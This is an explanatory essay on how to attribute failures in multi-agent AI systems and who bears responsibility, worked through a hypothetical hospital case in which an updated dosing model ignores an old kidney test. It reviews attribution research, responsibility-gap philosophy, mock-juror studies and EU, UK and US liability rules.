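When AI agents fail at a task, there may be no single right cause for software to find. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked the steps that caused failure in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would let them start by writing code. The paper argues that benchmarks with one correct answer make language models look worse at finding causes than they are, because these benchmarks mark other reasonable answers wrong.

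Experts could disagree just as reasonably about the hospital case. One might blame the first agent for searching an old copy of the records, while another might blame the second for accepting a kidney test without checking its date.

Chen and colleagues' definition could lead to a third answer. They place the decisive failure at the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch an error and misses it, that component is responsible, because the task could still have succeeded until then. They had software components in mind, but if the hospital applied the rule to people, the decisive failure would be the nurse's approval. The rule is sensible for an engineer who wants to repair a checking step. It would be a fair way to assign blame only if the nurse had a real chance of catching the error, but her screen did not show her the date.

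### Running the case again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to judging causes from logs at all. A reader of a finished log can see that an old kidney test came before a wrong dose, but not whether the test caused it. They want investigators to restore the system to a saved moment, change only the suspected cause, and let the system continue.

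Restoring a saved state accurately is difficult because the save can omit information that affects later behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script chose every action, so no language model added variation. Five restored copies of each state always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

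An investigator who only compared the copies with each other would have missed the problem. So would one who only checked whether the task succeeded, because the final result was the same in every case.

A hospital that rents its model usually can't restore the supplier's random numbers, but it can run each version of the case many times and compare how often each goes wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes this approach, re-running a step and measuring how the spread of outcomes shifts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah validated it only on two artificial examples.

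Suppose the hospital runs its case 50 times with each combination of kidney test and model version, and counts the dangerous doses. The results are invented:

| | New kidney test | Old kidney test |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Model after the update | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The older model usually detected that the test was four months old and requested a new one, but the updated model usually doesn't. Neither the old test nor the update does much harm alone, but together they produce a dangerous dose 60% of the time.

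One way to divide a joint effect among its causes is the Shapley value, which averages what each cause adds over every order in which they could occur. The old test adds 4 percentage points if it comes before the update and 60 if it comes after, an average of 32. The update adds nothing if it comes first and 56 points if it comes second, an average of 28, so the two causes contributed almost equally. These averages would be the same whether or not the supplier had warned the hospital about the change, so they don't measure fault.

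If the supplier has retired the old version, the hospital can fill in only the bottom row of the table, where the old test seems to explain everything. The evidence then no longer shows the supplier's contribution, and the failure is blamed entirely on the hospital's weekly copy of the records.

### Records that would settle it

When Chen and colleagues gave an AI investigator the complete record of each failure, it identified the step that caused the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the record left out each agent's inputs and the description of the system. They also judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because those logs contain only what the agents wrote.

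The hospital would need records from both sides:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Each agent's full input, with dates | Whether the second agent could tell that the test was old |
| Searches and their results | Whether the new test was available to the first agent |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether the update had reached this ward |
| Stored answers from the earlier version | How it treated old tests, if the supplier has retired it |
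| The nurse's screen and the time she spent | Whether she had a fair chance to notice |

The stored answers partly make up for the missing row of the replay. If the hospital has 40 earlier orders in which the kidney test was months old, and the agent asked for a new test in 38 of them, the hospital has good evidence that the update changed something. It could not get this evidence after the accident if it had kept only the final doses.

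### Is anyone to blame?

Even a perfect record of a failure might not show that anyone behaved badly. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do, so some of its actions will be nobody's fault, although people will still feel that somebody should be held responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

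The supplier could say in its defense that no engineer told the new model to ignore the dates of kidney tests, and that nobody noticed it had started to.

Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that there is no such gap. He argues that responsibility covers several practices, including demanding an explanation and holding someone accountable, and that they don't all fail when a machine behaves unexpectedly. Other critics question how much a person has to foresee to be responsible. The owner of a badly trained dog can be responsible for a bite without having predicted whom it would bite. Similarly, the supplier didn't have to foresee this particular fault to be responsible for it, because it knew that updates can change behaviour and chose which tests to run before releasing this one.

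This second reply is strong in the hospital's case. A test with a few out-of-date records would have revealed the change, and a company that sells dosing software could reasonably be expected to run one. Matthias's argument is stronger when no reasonable test would have found the fault. Even then, the responsibility gap covers only blame, because someone can owe the patient an explanation and money without having done wrong. Much of product liability law works this way.

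Blame can also fall on someone who doesn't deserve it, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest an automated system takes the blame and shields the technology and the organisation behind it, even if she had little control over what happened.

Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had ordered it to close. The operators thought the valve was closed, and they received much of the early blame. The hospital's screen had a similar fault, because it showed a normal kidney result but not when the test was done.

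The person in the crumple zone may be partly to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. US accident investigators blamed her inattention but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers badly and done too little about their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

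The nurse could have opened the laboratory results in another program, so she had some control. But the hospital had given her 70 orders and a screen without dates. A bank can create the same mismatch between responsibility and authority for its credit approvers.

### How mock jurors treat a doctor who overrules AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how ordinary people assign this kind of blame, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 1,334 US adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The descriptions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

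| AI's finding | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged the problem | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists fared much worse if they missed something the AI had flagged. Radiologists got little or no protection when an AI system made the same mistake they did, since the small differences from the first row could have been due to chance.

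Some participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. This reduced the share who sided with the patient from 73% to about half in the brain bleed case, but had much less effect in the cancer case. Measuring its software's error rates could therefore help a hospital support its staff in court as well as in their clinical work.

These results give clinicians a reason to defer to AI even when they doubt it. A radiologist who overrules a correct flag is much more likely to be found liable than if she had worked alone, while one who goes along with a wrong "all clear" is about as likely to be found liable as if she had worked alone. The nurse went along with the software, so the middle row is closest to her case, and about half or more of such jurors might still find against her. The comparison is loose because she isn't a radiologist and the participants answered individually,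 without discussing the case as a real jury would.

### Suing the maker in the EU

If the hospital is in an EU country and installed the system in January 2027, the woman could rely on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the supplier was careless.

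The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, whether it runs inside a device or on its own. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. The supplier of an AI system is therefore a manufacturer, just like a company that makes infusion pumps. If the supplier built the system on another company's model, that company could also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

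Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. The supplier can't use this defence for a defect that came from its own update, because the software was still under its control. It would also be liable if it failed to provide an update needed to keep the product safe. If an update changes a product substantially, the changed product counts as newly placed on the market. A system sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if an update in 2027 changed it substantially, but would otherwise stay under the old ones.

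Evidence would be the woman's main problem, since she has neither the log nor the old model. Two parts of the directive help her.

The first is that a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The hospital's log, with its four-month-old test, would probably be enough. She could then ask for the supplier's tests of the update and its record of what changed.

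The second is a set of presumptions, which the supplier can rebut. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the supplier fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove. The woman then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The replay table would be more than enough to show this, and the 40 stored orders might be too.

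The nurse's approval doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the patient, because a manufacturer stays fully liable even when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The supplier may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The hospital isn't a manufacturer under these rules unless it substantially modified the product. Connecting an agent to a weekly copy of the records might count as a substantial modification, but the supplier would find that hard to argue if it had allowed such connections.

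These rules help patients much more than bank customers. They cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. A customer whose bank's agent sent £8,000 to a thief could not use them to recover the money.

### What the AI Act asks of each party

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies and public bodies but provides no compensation for the people they harm. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. Software that calculates drug doses is a high-risk system under the Act because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

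The provider, here the supplier, must manage risks, test for accuracy, write clear instructions, and monitor the system after the sale. It must also design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can supervise it effectively. The deployer, here the hospital, must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data suit the system's purpose. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

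Human overseers have no comparable list of duties. The Act requires the system to let a person like the nurse understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. A screen that hides the date of a kidney test makes correct interpretation almost impossible. The supplier is at fault if it designed the screen that way, but the hospital is at fault if it hid the date to save space. In either case, the hospital is responsible for the 70 orders in a shift.

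None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by those dates will generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. In 2027, the woman's lawyers would have to rely on existing medical device rules to show a breach of mandatory safety requirements. After August 2028, they could also rely on a breach of the AI Act.

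### Executives in Britain

Unlike the EU rules, British financial regulation can also hold an individual executive responsible. Under the senior managers regime, each important area of a bank has a named senior manager. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the manager personally by showing that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

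Mills would keep the regime as it is. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. That would help, because nobody yet knows how much testing of a supplier's update counts as reasonable. An executive can't examine every change to a model, but she can make sure someone reruns old cases through the updated model before the bank relies on it.

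An older case shows how regulators might approach the question. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had relied too much on assurances from the company running the platform and had not done enough to check that the company was ready. Most UK firms in the 2026 survey said they also relied on suppliers' assurances for AI from outside.

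The regime doesn't cover hospitals. If it did, the executive in charge of clinical software would have to explain why the hospital accepted an update without testing it and why an agent that chose doses used week-old data. She would be a better person to ask than the nurse, because she could have changed both.

### Doctors in the United States

In the United States, a patient injured by a dose that software recommended is most likely to sue the person who signed the order, such as a physician who approved the dose. Malpractice law varies by state, but the patient generally has to show that the physician gave worse care than a reasonable colleague would have and that this caused the injury. The software's recommendation is only one of the circumstances considered in judging that care. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, advised in 2024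 that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI and accountable for harm that results.

A physician could still avoid liability under the reasonable-colleague test if most of her colleagues would also have trusted the screen. But she could also be found negligent, because checking a recent kidney test before prescribing enoxaparin is ordinary practice. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence as well.

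An experiment with about 2,000 US adults, reported by Kevin Tobia and colleagues in 2021, suggests that jurors take into account both the AI's advice and the usual standard of care. Participants judged physicians who accepted AI advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect physicians in the same way. The order for the woman looked standard on the screen and was dangerous only because of the missing test, so jurors might have some sympathy for a physician who accepted it.

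A claim against the supplier is less certain in the US than in the EU, because US courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. The American Medical Association wants developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for its failures. That policy would help less in this case, because a physician approved the order and the supplier could argue that the system was not autonomous.

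### Different answers for the same patient

Applied to the woman's case, these approaches point to different parties:

| Approach | What matters | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When's decisive error | Earliest correction that would have prevented the harm | The first agent, and so the hospital that connected it to old data |
| Chen and colleagues' definition, if it covers people | The last missed check | The nurse |
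| Replay with both model versions | What each cause adds | The hospital's old data and the supplier's update |
| EU product liability | A defect under the maker's control | The supplier |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Duties that a party broke | The supplier for design, the hospital for data and staffing |
| Senior managers regime, if it covered hospitals | Reasonable steps | The executive in charge |
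| US malpractice law | What a reasonable colleague would have done | The approving clinician and her employer |

Several of these answers can be right at once. In the EU, the woman could recover her full loss from the supplier, which could then seek a share from the hospital. The supplier can't use a contract with the hospital to reduce what it owes her, but the two can agree in advance how to divide the cost. They should also agree on who tests each update, how long the old version stays available, and who keeps the logs. Without those terms, the supplier will have the evidence about the update, the hospital will have the evidence about the old data, and neither will be eager to share it.

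The nurse has the least evidence of anyone. She can't show that the date was missing from her screen unless the hospital stored an image of it, and a later version of the software may display the date.
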